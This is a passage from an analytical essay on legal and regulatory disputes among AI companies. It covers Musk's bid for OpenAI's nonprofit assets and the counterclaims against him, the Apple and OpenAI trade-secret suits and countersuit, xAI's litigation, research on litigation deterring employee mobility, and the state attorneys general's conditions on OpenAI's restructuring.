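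OpenAI replied that Musk and his co-investors had sent the bid to its board and that the bid "was no 'petitioning' of any government body or court", according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk can't avoid counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). This seems right about the bid letter itself. But Musk had also urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI auction the charity's assets, and a price floor works mainly by influencing what officials will approve. The more OpenAI complains about the floor, the closer it comes to complaining about Musk's lobbying, which petitioning immunity would normally protect. Its complaints about investors and staff don't run into that immunity.

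Gonzalez Rogers let both counterclaims proceed on 12 August 2025. She found the allegations legally sufficient (Sophia, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*) and held that the litigation privilege didn't cover Musk's publicity for the bid. The counterclaims concern his public sharing of the letter, which OpenAI called a tactic to inflate its valuation (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). A bidder who writes privately to a board would therefore be much safer than one whose lawyer contacts a newspaper first.

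The ruling doesn't mean that the bid was a sham, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss doesn't test the facts alleged.

In early December 2026, the counterclaims still depended on a possible second phase of the case, and nobody had reported a ruling or settlement on them.

OpenAI may not gain much by pursuing these claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private company can get an injunction or restitution, meaning the return of money that the defendant took from it, but not damages. OpenAI's money went to its advisers, so Musk has nothing to return. The interference claim allows damages, and OpenAI has also asked for punitive damages, but OpenAI must prove that Musk actually disrupted a relationship through an independently wrongful act. The wrongful act OpenAI relies on is the breach of the Unfair Competition Law, so if the claim under that law fails, the interference claim probably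 will too.

OpenAI also calls the bid an "incipient violation" of antitrust law because it threatened to reduce competition. After the trial, the judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Swift took this as a bad sign for Musk's antitrust claims. It is about as bad a sign for OpenAI's claim that the bid threatened competition.

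### Whether the charity benefited

The best argument for the bid is that the nonprofit needed someone to challenge its price. Its directors were negotiating with a company most of them also helped run, and every investor on the other side wanted the charity's share to be small. Both attorneys general could reject a bad deal, but neither had a market price to compare it with. Musk's outside bid gave them one, even if he made it to annoy Altman. OpenAI complained that the bid raised the floor for the nonprofit's valuation, but a higher floor might have brought the charity more money.

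There is little sign that the nonprofit got more because of Musk's bid. Its stake rose from a reported 25% before the bid to 26% afterwards, and nearly all of the increase in the stake's dollar value came from the company's growth. The nonprofit also kept control of the business, which has some value, but OpenAI decided on this after months of talks with the attorneys general and public criticism from former employees. The bid may have strengthened the officials' bargaining position, but no public evidence establishes whether it did.

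Refusing the offer looks like a good decision in hindsight. The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, some 70% more than Musk had offered. But he was offering cash, and the stake is only worth that much if somebody will buy it. His bid was also a credible floor on the price only if he could pay it, so the attorneys general would have been sensible to ask him for proof of funds before giving his number any weight.

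### The rules for listed companies

Securities regulators have dealt with doubtful bids for much longer, because a false one can move a share price within minutes. In the US, Rule 14e-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids bidders to announce a planned tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, unless they intend to start it within a reasonable time and complete it. They also may not make such an announcement to manipulate the share price, or without reasonably believing that they will have the money.

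The SEC used the rule against Jonathan Larmore, a property investor who announced an offer for shares in the office company WeWork in November 2023. He had bought options that would pay out if the price jumped, but he published the announcement so late in the day that they expired worthless.

OpenAI's allegations about intention and financing are close to what Rule 14e-8 prohibits. The rule didn't help OpenAI because Musk offered to buy assets, and the nonprofit had no shareholders who could receive a tender offer. OpenAI had to rely instead on a general state law about unfair business practices, which leaves a judge to decide afterwards what counts as an unserious bid.

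The UK's Takeover Code, which applies mainly to publicly traded companies, avoids much of the argument about motive by setting a deadline. Once a possible bidder has been named publicly, it normally has 28 days to announce a firm offer or say that it won't make one. If it makes a firm cash offer, a bank or other adviser must confirm that it has the money. If it says it won't make an offer, it generally can't bid again for six months. The target can ask for more time if talks are going well.

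Under a rule like this, Musk would have had until 10 March 2025 to prove he had the financing or withdraw, instead of the three months he gave himself. Honest bidders would lose little. The rule wouldn't have prevented the first few days of headlines, but it would have removed any price floor set by an unfinanced bid fairly quickly.

### Perplexity's offer for Chrome

On the day of Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, the AI search company Perplexity offered Google $34.5 billion in cash for its Chrome web browser. Perplexity, then worth about $18 billion, said that investors would cover the full price but didn't name them. Google hadn't put Chrome up for sale.

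Perplexity's offer for Chrome resembled Musk's for OpenAI in its size, publicity and timing. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search and was deciding on a remedy. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell Chrome. Perplexity's offer suggested that a forced sale would find a buyer. Perplexity had launched its own browser the month before, so it stood to gain if Google lost Chrome, whoever bought it.

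But the offer could hardly hurt Google. Google's directors had no charity to compensate, so an outside bid didn't oblige them to justify anything. Google also wasn't raising money from nervous investors, and probably few of its employees expected to end up working for Perplexity. The offer could matter only if Mehta ordered a sale, and on 2 September he declined to. Perplexity spent very little money and got a lot of press coverage, which may have been most of what it wanted.

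## Suing over a rival's partners and recruits

A lawsuit can worry a rival's partners and engineers because the plaintiff can sue them too, whereas Perplexity's offer gave Google's little to worry about. In August 2025, Musk's companies sued both Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. Less than a year later, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who had gone to work there over hardware secrets.

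OpenAI is rich enough to pay almost any legal bill, but it would have much more trouble replacing distribution on hundreds of millions of phones or a team that knows how to build a phone.

### The case against ChatGPT on the iPhone

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would build ChatGPT into its products. X Corp and xAI later sued in Texas, alleging that Apple had made ChatGPT the exclusive chatbot in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and had illegally shut out competitors, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

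MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk's ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026) gives more of the plaintiffs' argument, though its headline is misleading because the case went on. The plaintiffs argued that anyone who wants a chatbot for the iPhone's key tasks has to use ChatGPT, even if they would prefer Grok. As a result, they said, OpenAI receives billions of prompts that no competitor sees, and competitors struggle to grow and improve without them. They also accused Apple of lowering competing chatbots in its App Store rankings and delaying its reviews of their apps, partly to protect the iPhone from "super apps", which combine many services and so make it matter less which phone someone owns.

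An exclusive contract isn't illegal in itself. The plaintiffs must prove that this one was exclusive, that it closed off a substantial share of a market, and that it harmed competition as a whole, not just Grok. Courts often look for a share of at least 30% or 40%, so the definition of the market matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of US chatbot use is on iPhones, and that a tenth of this goes through Apple's built-in link and the rest through apps and websites. The deal would then close off only 4% of all chatbot use, but it would close off every iPhone if the market were assistants built into smartphones.

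The best precedent for Musk's companies is the search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those contracts covered about half of US search queries. Mehta accepted that a search engine improves by learning from its users' queries, so competitors cut off from users fall further behind. In their Texas suit, Musk's companies make much the same argument about the prompts users send to chatbots.

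Their case is weaker than the one against Google in at least two ways. Google had held around 90% of the search market for a decade, whereas the chatbot market is new and still changing quickly. iPhone owners can also install Grok in about a minute, and people who care which chatbot they use seem likely to do that.

The theory of raising rivals' costs fits this complaint better than it fits most others in the AI industry, because an exclusive contract for something scarce is one of the theory's standard examples. But the deal also gave iPhone owners a useful feature. Under McAfee and colleagues' model, a small firm's suit is suspicious when the conduct it attacks mostly helps customers, and a jury could reasonably find that this deal mostly helped them or that it didn't.

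*Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Apple has since mostly abandoned the ChatGPT integration and partnered with Google's Gemini. The switch leaves much less for an injunction to stop. It also helps OpenAI's defence, because a contract that a competitor can win two years later hasn't shut everyone out. The plaintiffs can still seek damages for the period when ChatGPT was the only chatbot Apple had integrated. There is no evidence that the lawsuit caused Apple to switch.

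### Apple leaves the case

On 14 September 2026, X Corp and SpaceXAI told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple. Their filing didn't explain why. They asked Judge Mark Pittman to dismiss the claims with prejudice, and he did so the same day, Katz reports. OpenAI remained a defendant and asked to see the agreement, but the court refused, according to Law360.

OpenAI had a financial reason to ask. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the damage it caused, and the Supreme Court decided in 1981 that a member who pays can't make the others contribute. Courts generally triple the damages, then subtract whatever other defendants have paid to settle. If a jury found $1 billion of damage, OpenAI would owe $3 billion, or $2.8 billion if Apple had settled for $200 million. The amount matters only if OpenAI loses, so the court could reasonably wait until then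 to consider it.

The agreement could also include nonmonetary terms, such as better treatment for Grok on the iPhone, though nobody outside the deal can tell. If it does, Musk's companies may have won some of the distribution they were suing over.

The settlement is poor evidence that the claims were good, because Apple had two good reasons to settle even a weak claim. By September, it had been suing OpenAI for two months, which made sharing a defence with OpenAI awkward. It had also moved on from the deal it was defending.

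OpenAI now has to defend Apple's decision before a Fort Worth jury in March 2027 without Apple as a co-defendant. It can still subpoena Apple for documents and testimony. But with Apple absent, the plaintiffs can blame it for whatever looks bad, and Apple no longer has any money at stake in answering them.

### What xAI couldn't show about its engineers

xAI's other suit, filed in California in September 2025, was about staff. It accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information with them, including source code. The complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on Grok.

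The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires a plaintiff to identify information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner took reasonable steps to protect. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant wrongly acquired, used or disclosed it. A company that sues a former engineer's new employer has to connect that employer to the wrongdoing, because the engineer could have stolen files without the employer wanting them or knowing about them.

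Judge Rita Lin found this connection missing. She dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026 and gave xAI until mid-March to revise it. xAI added an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged a new recruit to discuss work he had done for his previous employer. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June. According to Stanciuc, she found that xAI was speculating and had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation under the federal act.

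xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin thought it would be "futile" for xAI to try again. Her ruling was about OpenAI and doesn't settle what Li did.

This rule is hard on an honest plaintiff. xAI could check its own servers to see what an engineer had copied, but only OpenAI could see what happened to the files afterwards. Discovery might have shown it, but xAI had to allege enough facts before it could get discovery. Still, the alternative seems worse. If an engineer's departure and some missing files were enough to get discovery, any AI company that lost an employee to a competitor could demand to read that competitor's internal messages, and these companies lose employees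 to one another all the time.

On 13 July OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, saying that the case "should never have been filed". xAI had given notice hours earlier that it would appeal. OpenAI has to show bad faith to recover its costs, and a reversal on appeal would remove the basis for any award. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a ruling on the request. An award of that size is unlikely to deter Musk from suing again.

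### Apple's evidence

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, three days before OpenAI asked for those fees. The defendants include io Products, which OpenAI bought for about $6.5 billion in 2025, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) is far more specific than anything xAI is reported to have offered, but it presents only Apple's allegations so far.

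Liu spent eight years as an electrical engineer on the iPhone and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop. Around 9 February, he allegedly discovered that a bug still let him into Apple's file storage and told a former colleague at Apple that this was "so funny". Over the next few weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards. Apple says he was also recruiting the colleague and advised her how to copy files so as "to avoid trouble with the security team". She joined OpenAI in April.

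The allegations about Tan matter more for the case against OpenAI. He worked at Apple for 24 years, led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple says he told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate allegedly replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". Apple also says Tan and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal Apple document describing its security checks on departing employees. It further alleges that OpenAI or its partners got an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed.

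If that is true, OpenAI did much more than receive information. A court can usually treat what a senior executive knows and does in his job as the company's knowledge and conduct. Apple's file logs and messages also resemble the evidence that made Alder's suit legitimate in the earlier example. It would be very hard to call this suit a sham, even if Apple wants to delay a competitor's first device.

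Both sides' accounts of what happened before the suit are unreliable. Apple said it wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a response. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI published emails and said that Apple's lawyer had contacted the wrong person after confusing two surnames.

The emails suggest that this is only partly right. Apple's lawyer sent OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, a letter about former Apple employees keeping confidential information, and asked when Chang was free to discuss it. Minutes later the lawyer sent Chang a message meant for one of those employees, thanking the employee for a phone call. Chang complained to Apple that its lawyer was lying about having spoken to him, and the lawyer apologised the next day.

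OpenAI did respond, but it complained about the lawyer instead of discussing the letter. OpenAI also says Apple told it that it was "resolving any issues", but in the email those words describe the former employee's offer to cooperate. OpenAI fairly complains that Apple then went quiet for nearly five months before suing. It says Apple never raised the specific allegations with it during that time.

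OpenAI's evidence about Liu is better. It published messages in which Apple employees kept asking him for help after he had left. With Liu's permission, one colleague stayed signed in to Liu's personal iCloud account for days to copy work files. On 5 March someone in a group conversation called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave. OpenAI says that former Apple employees often keep access to files they don't want because Apple manages access badly.

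The messages make Apple look careless, which may matter because a company must take reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But helping old colleagues wouldn't explain the most serious allegations, that he downloaded dozens of files and coached a recruit on avoiding the security team. Shultz thought OpenAI was probably right about how Apple treats people who leave, but was still struck by how brazen the alleged behaviour was.

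### The order against OpenAI

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction in August 2026. It had first offered to hold off if OpenAI agreed, among other demands, to stop using Apple's information, preserve evidence, and allow forensic inspections of devices, email and cloud storage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*.

Judge Edward Davila first ruled on discovery. On 13 October he ordered the defendants to quickly answer a limited set of requests for records, and allowed Apple to question three individuals, as well as representatives of OpenAI and io, under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken".

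At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information by its former employees at OpenAI. He was less keen on an inspection of every device and storage system that might contain Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400, and knew who they were, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

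OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Two weeks later, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to tell Apple more about its employees' devices and recruitment practices.

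By late November, Apple was saying that OpenAI had "already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*). This fits with Davila's remarks and OpenAI's promise, but it doesn't mean that Davila has found OpenAI guilty of theft. Judges often turn such a promise into an order and leave the question of what happened for trial.

An order against using stolen secrets should do little harm to an innocent company, and OpenAI says it has "no need or desire" for Apple's. But it is hard to decide what counts as a secret. Apple's list includes which approaches it tried and rejected, who its specialised suppliers are, and how its suppliers and internal teams work together. An engineer who spent years watching a manufacturing process fail can't forget that it failed. If she steers OpenAI away from the same mistake, Apple could accuse her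 of using its secret even though she could say she was drawing on her experience. A cautious company might move her to other work, and then the order would slow it down even if she took nothing.

Nobody has produced evidence that the suit delayed OpenAI's device. But the suit came at a bad time, because OpenAI was preparing to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and would have to tell investors about serious legal risks.

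### OpenAI's countersuit

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said that someone who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple had taken confidential files about an unreleased product, and it asked for time to investigate, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 27 November.

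OpenAI says that Apple unlawfully pressured suppliers not to work with it. If true, this could badly damage OpenAI, which has never manufactured a consumer device, because the firms with the most relevant experience tend to depend on Apple. Apple says that OpenAI arranged to use Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged two other established Apple suppliers, so any pressure evidently had not deterred every supplier by 2025. Apple may also lawfully insist that suppliers keep its secrets and honour their contracts, so OpenAI will need evidence of threats that went further.

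OpenAI says that Apple encourages employees to work through their personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal accounts when they leave, and then monitors what remains to "ensnare" them. It also says that Apple's suit relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages. Messages that OpenAI published show how this could happen, as Liu warned a colleague in them that news from his new employer might appear on an Apple laptop. But Apple says it found his messages on computers it owned, and companies generally have wide rights to search their own equipment.

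The claim about OpenAI's secrets concerns a man the filing calls Employee X, who spent six months at OpenAI. Before returning to Apple, he allegedly sent over a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts, including engineering data and pictures of an unreleased device. OpenAI suggests he may have joined to take them. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information, says its own investigation found none of it, and calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) and Tsai.

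OpenAI's October filing also alleged that Employee X presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. That could be the most important allegation in the countersuit, because it ties the new employer to the files. Without it, OpenAI would be making roughly the same argument it defeated in xAI's case.

| Who accuses whom | What the worker allegedly took | What ties the new employer to it | State in December 2026 |
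|---|---|---|---|
| xAI accuses OpenAI | Confidential information about Grok | Too little, according to the judge | Dismissed; xAI gave notice of appeal |
| Apple accuses OpenAI | Dozens of files on hardware, and parts for interviews | Its chief hardware officer allegedly asked for the parts | Trial in July 2027 |
| OpenAI accuses Apple | Over a hundred files on an unreleased device | Senior executives allegedly saw a presentation of the plans | Undecided |

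Apple and OpenAI could both be right, since each could have taken the other's secrets. They may settle before anyone finds out. Shultz compares the dispute to the one between Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Uber paid $245 million to settle that case in 2018.

### Does suing keep people from leaving?

OpenAI says Apple sued partly to slow a potential competitor and partly to discourage Apple employees from leaving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). Apple's motive is hard to establish, but researchers have studied whether the tactic works.

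Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied US semiconductor companies in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (2009). They used patents to follow inventors from one company to another, because a patent names the inventor and usually the employer. They measured how much knowledge moved with an inventor by checking how often the new employer's later patents cited the old employer's. They compared companies that had often sued over patents with companies that hadn't.

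When a company hires an inventor, it normally starts to build more on the work of the inventor's previous employer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this effect was significantly smaller when the previous employer had a record of suing, especially if the new employer was a start-up. Inventors who left such employers seemed to bring less of their knowledge with them.

In a second study, *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave* (2015), the same three researchers asked whether people moved at all. Inventors at litigious companies were less likely to leave for another company in the industry. A reputation for suing also changed which people left, as the title describes.

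Suppose an engineer would be worth $3 million more to a new employer than it would pay her, and there is a 10% chance that hiring her leads to a lawsuit costing $20 million. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $2 million, so the company hires her. If her old employer's reputation for suing raises the chance to 25%, the expected cost is $5 million and the company doesn't hire her. It would still hire someone worth $8 million more than their pay. A start-up that couldn't survive a $20 million lawsuit might hire neither of them.

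These studies can't rule out other explanations. Companies that sue often may keep their employees for other reasons, such as higher pay or more valuable technology. Patent citations are also a rough measure of knowledge. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to avoid the other company's patents, but it might still use what its recruits learned in ways that never appear in a patent.

It is also unclear how well findings about patents apply to trade secrets. A patent is public, so a company can read it and design around it, and a patent suit normally targets the company that makes the product. A trade secret suit can name the engineer personally, as Apple's does, and lead to a search of her phone, so it should frighten an ordinary employee more than a patent suit would.

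These lawsuits are more important in California because the state has treated non-compete clauses as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions. Such clauses forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California courts also refuse to block someone from taking a job merely because she would inevitably use what she knows. Employers in most other states may be able to enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, but those in California rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and patents.

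Non-compete clauses seem to keep employees from leaving. Michigan repealed its ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then became less likely to change employers than inventors in comparable states. California's AI companies can't get that effect from a contract, so a reputation for suing is one of the few substitutes. Much of the semiconductor industry was also in California, so the results of Agarwal and colleagues probably didn't depend on non-compete clauses.

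I expect the threat of a lawsuit to be a weak deterrent against hiring the best-known AI researchers, because they are worth so much to a frontier developer that it will accept the risk.

The deterrent effect of such lawsuits is probably stronger for less famous engineers and for start-ups that want to hire them. In July Apple said that over 400 of its former employees were working at OpenAI, and in November OpenAI said that 400 people had moved from Apple. Both figures are too round to show whether departures slowed after Apple sued.

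## Asking governments to act against a rival

A company that sues a rival needs evidence and expensive lawyers, has to wait a year or more for a trial, and may be countersued. Meta only had to write a letter to ask California to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI has also complained to governments about Musk, the largest technology companies and its Chinese competitors.

### Why complaints are cheap and often fail

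Almost anyone can complain to an official about a company without having to prove standing, which Musk had to do in his lawsuit. Because there is no lawsuit between the two companies, the target can't demand the complainant's emails or file a counterclaim. Petitioning immunity protects the complaint even if the motive is selfish. The complainant may tell only one side of the story, but deliberately lying to a federal agency is a crime.

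If the official acts, the state handles the case from there. Attorneys general and competition authorities can order a company to hand over documents before they accuse it of anything. xAI, by contrast, had to allege enough facts to get discovery, but did not allege enough.

A complaint costs so little that even a tiny chance of success can justify it. Suppose a letter costs $50,000 in lawyers' time and has one chance in a thousand of producing a decision worth $100 million to the sender. The letter is worth $100,000 on average, twice its cost. Free-riding is also less of a problem when the cost is this low.

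The drawback is that the complainant can't control what happens next. An official can ignore the letter, or investigate for a year and then approve the deal on conditions that don't help the complainant, who usually can't appeal. Officials can also consider motive from the start, whereas a judge applying the sham test can consider it only if the suit is baseless. Because complaining costs so little, a complaint is poor evidence that the sender believes it, and officials have good reason to discount a rival's letter unless it contains something they can check.

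### The letters about OpenAI's restructuring

On 12 December 2024, Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could have the tax status of a charity until they were ready to make money (CalMatters 2025, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). This is a reasonable worry about tax law, but blocking the restructuring would also have made it harder for one of Meta's main competitors to raise money.

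Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, on 7 January 2025. He asked them to arrange competitive bidding for OpenAI's charitable assets so that the charity would get market value for them, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). He said he was writing on behalf of large AI investors who wanted to bid, according to Today in the Markets' *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake*.

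An auction would have tested the price better than a negotiation inside OpenAI. NZ Herald pointed out that it could also have let an outside investor take a large stake in the company and control it. Musk made his own bid five weeks after the letter. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that "Elon is engaging in lawfare", Deccan Herald (2025) reported.

Neither state arranged an auction. In April 2025, Bonta's office said it wouldn't join Musk's lawsuit because he hadn't shown that joining would benefit the public and he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer answered that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged. The bid had apparently made Musk somewhat less credible to an official who could have helped him a great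 deal.

### The conditions of October 2025

Delaware and California let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in late October 2025. Delaware formally stated that it did not object, and California signed an agreement with OpenAI. The two states' terms overlap heavily. They are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

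The nonprofit holds special shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.

On safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests and consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

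The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including information about safety.

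OpenAI also promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. When Local News Matters compared the boards around the time of the Musk trial, they differed by only one person. OpenAI still had a few months to meet the two-director commitment.

Under further terms that California obtained, OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year and make senior people available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

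These terms are less strict than they sound. California's agreement requires notice of the most important changes but doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop one. The nonprofit's board may also choose to give up its special shares. The states mostly made the safety committee's existing powers harder to remove. According to California's agreement, those powers date from a September 2024 board decision, and the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release.

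Outside critics worried more about whether anyone would use these powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions. They have a point, because directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule themselves. California required these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a rather weak remedy.

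Toberoff had the opposite complaint, that the states had approved a deal at all. He said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Delaware's review had taken more than a year. California's agreement doesn't affect anyone's rights in other litigation, so Musk could continue his suit.

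### How much the competitors' letters mattered

Both reviews began before the competitors sent their letters. Public Citizen first asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI on 9 January 2024, according to its follow-up letter of 5 March (Public Citizen (2024)). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news reports about OpenAI's plans. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted "the last year and a half", according to TipRanks, so it would have begun in spring 2024. Meta and Musk wrote months after that.

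In April 2025, two groups with no competing AI business asked for action. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta by nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be diverted for private profit. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to oppose moving control of the technology from a charity to a for-profit company.

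On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware says the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI credited talks with both offices and with civic leaders.

The table compares what each party is known to have wanted with what it got.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No conversion to a for-profit company | Conversion approved under a revised plan |
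| Musk | Competitive bidding for the charity's assets | No auction; Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis |
| Not for Private Gain | Control of the technology to stay with the charity | Formal control stayed |
| The two attorneys general | Priority for safety, fair treatment of the charity | Safety terms, a 26% stake |
| California | OpenAI to stay in the state | Headquarters to remain there, subject to the boards' duties |

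The final terms are much closer to what civil society and the officials wanted than to what the competitors wanted. Some terms clearly came from the officials' own concerns. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They said that the company's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). A month later, the California agreement included a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

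OpenAI's promise to stay in California also helped win approval, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Asianet Newsable. Altman had spoken to Bonta about it a couple of weeks earlier. A state official has reason to want jobs kept in California, though that has little to do with protecting a charity for all of humanity.

Musk may have had more influence through his first lawsuit than through his letter. He filed it in February 2024, and within a week Public Citizen cited it to Bonta as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission (*New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*). An official who distrusts a competitor can still use the competitor's evidence, especially when a group without a commercial interest repeats it. Public records don't show how much weight either office gave Musk's evidence.

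OpenAI tried to use the overlap against the petitioners, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that three of the petition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". The overlap doesn't make the positions wrong, and Public Citizen had questioned OpenAI's charitable status seven weeks before Musk first sued. OpenAI made better arguments elsewhere in the letter, such as that the nonprofit received a fair-value stake, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it moved into its subsidiary in 2019.

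### OpenAI asks the same officials to investigate Musk

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Jennings asking them to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had described a similar request by Musk as lawfare.

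Kwon argued that Musk's attacks would undermine "the very successes that your offices achieved" in the October agreements (The Hill, 2026). The argument was shrewd because Musk was asking a court to undo a settlement that both officials had publicly praised. Kwon also said Musk wanted to put the technology's future in the hands of competitors who "spurn any responsibility for safety".

The letter also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of working together against OpenAI. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that the letter cited a *New Yorker* story, published the same day, which said Musk had hired investigators to collect damaging information about Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the two men's conduct coordinated.

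There is little public evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg coordinated. Musk asked Zuckerberg to help finance his bid, but Meta never joined it. Even if the two men planned their letters to officials together, the *Pennington* decision protects joint lobbying. OpenAI would need evidence that they agreed to do something else, such as refusing to deal with its suppliers.

Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either state had opened an investigation. Both officials had good reason to stay out of it, since investigating one side just before a jury heard the main dispute would have looked like helping the other.

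### Complaints about Microsoft and other large companies

Google reportedly asked the FTC in late 2024 to end Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models on its cloud. The claim comes from The Information, which cited one unnamed person directly involved. Reuters' *Google asks FTC to break up Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI* (2024) repeated the story without confirming it.

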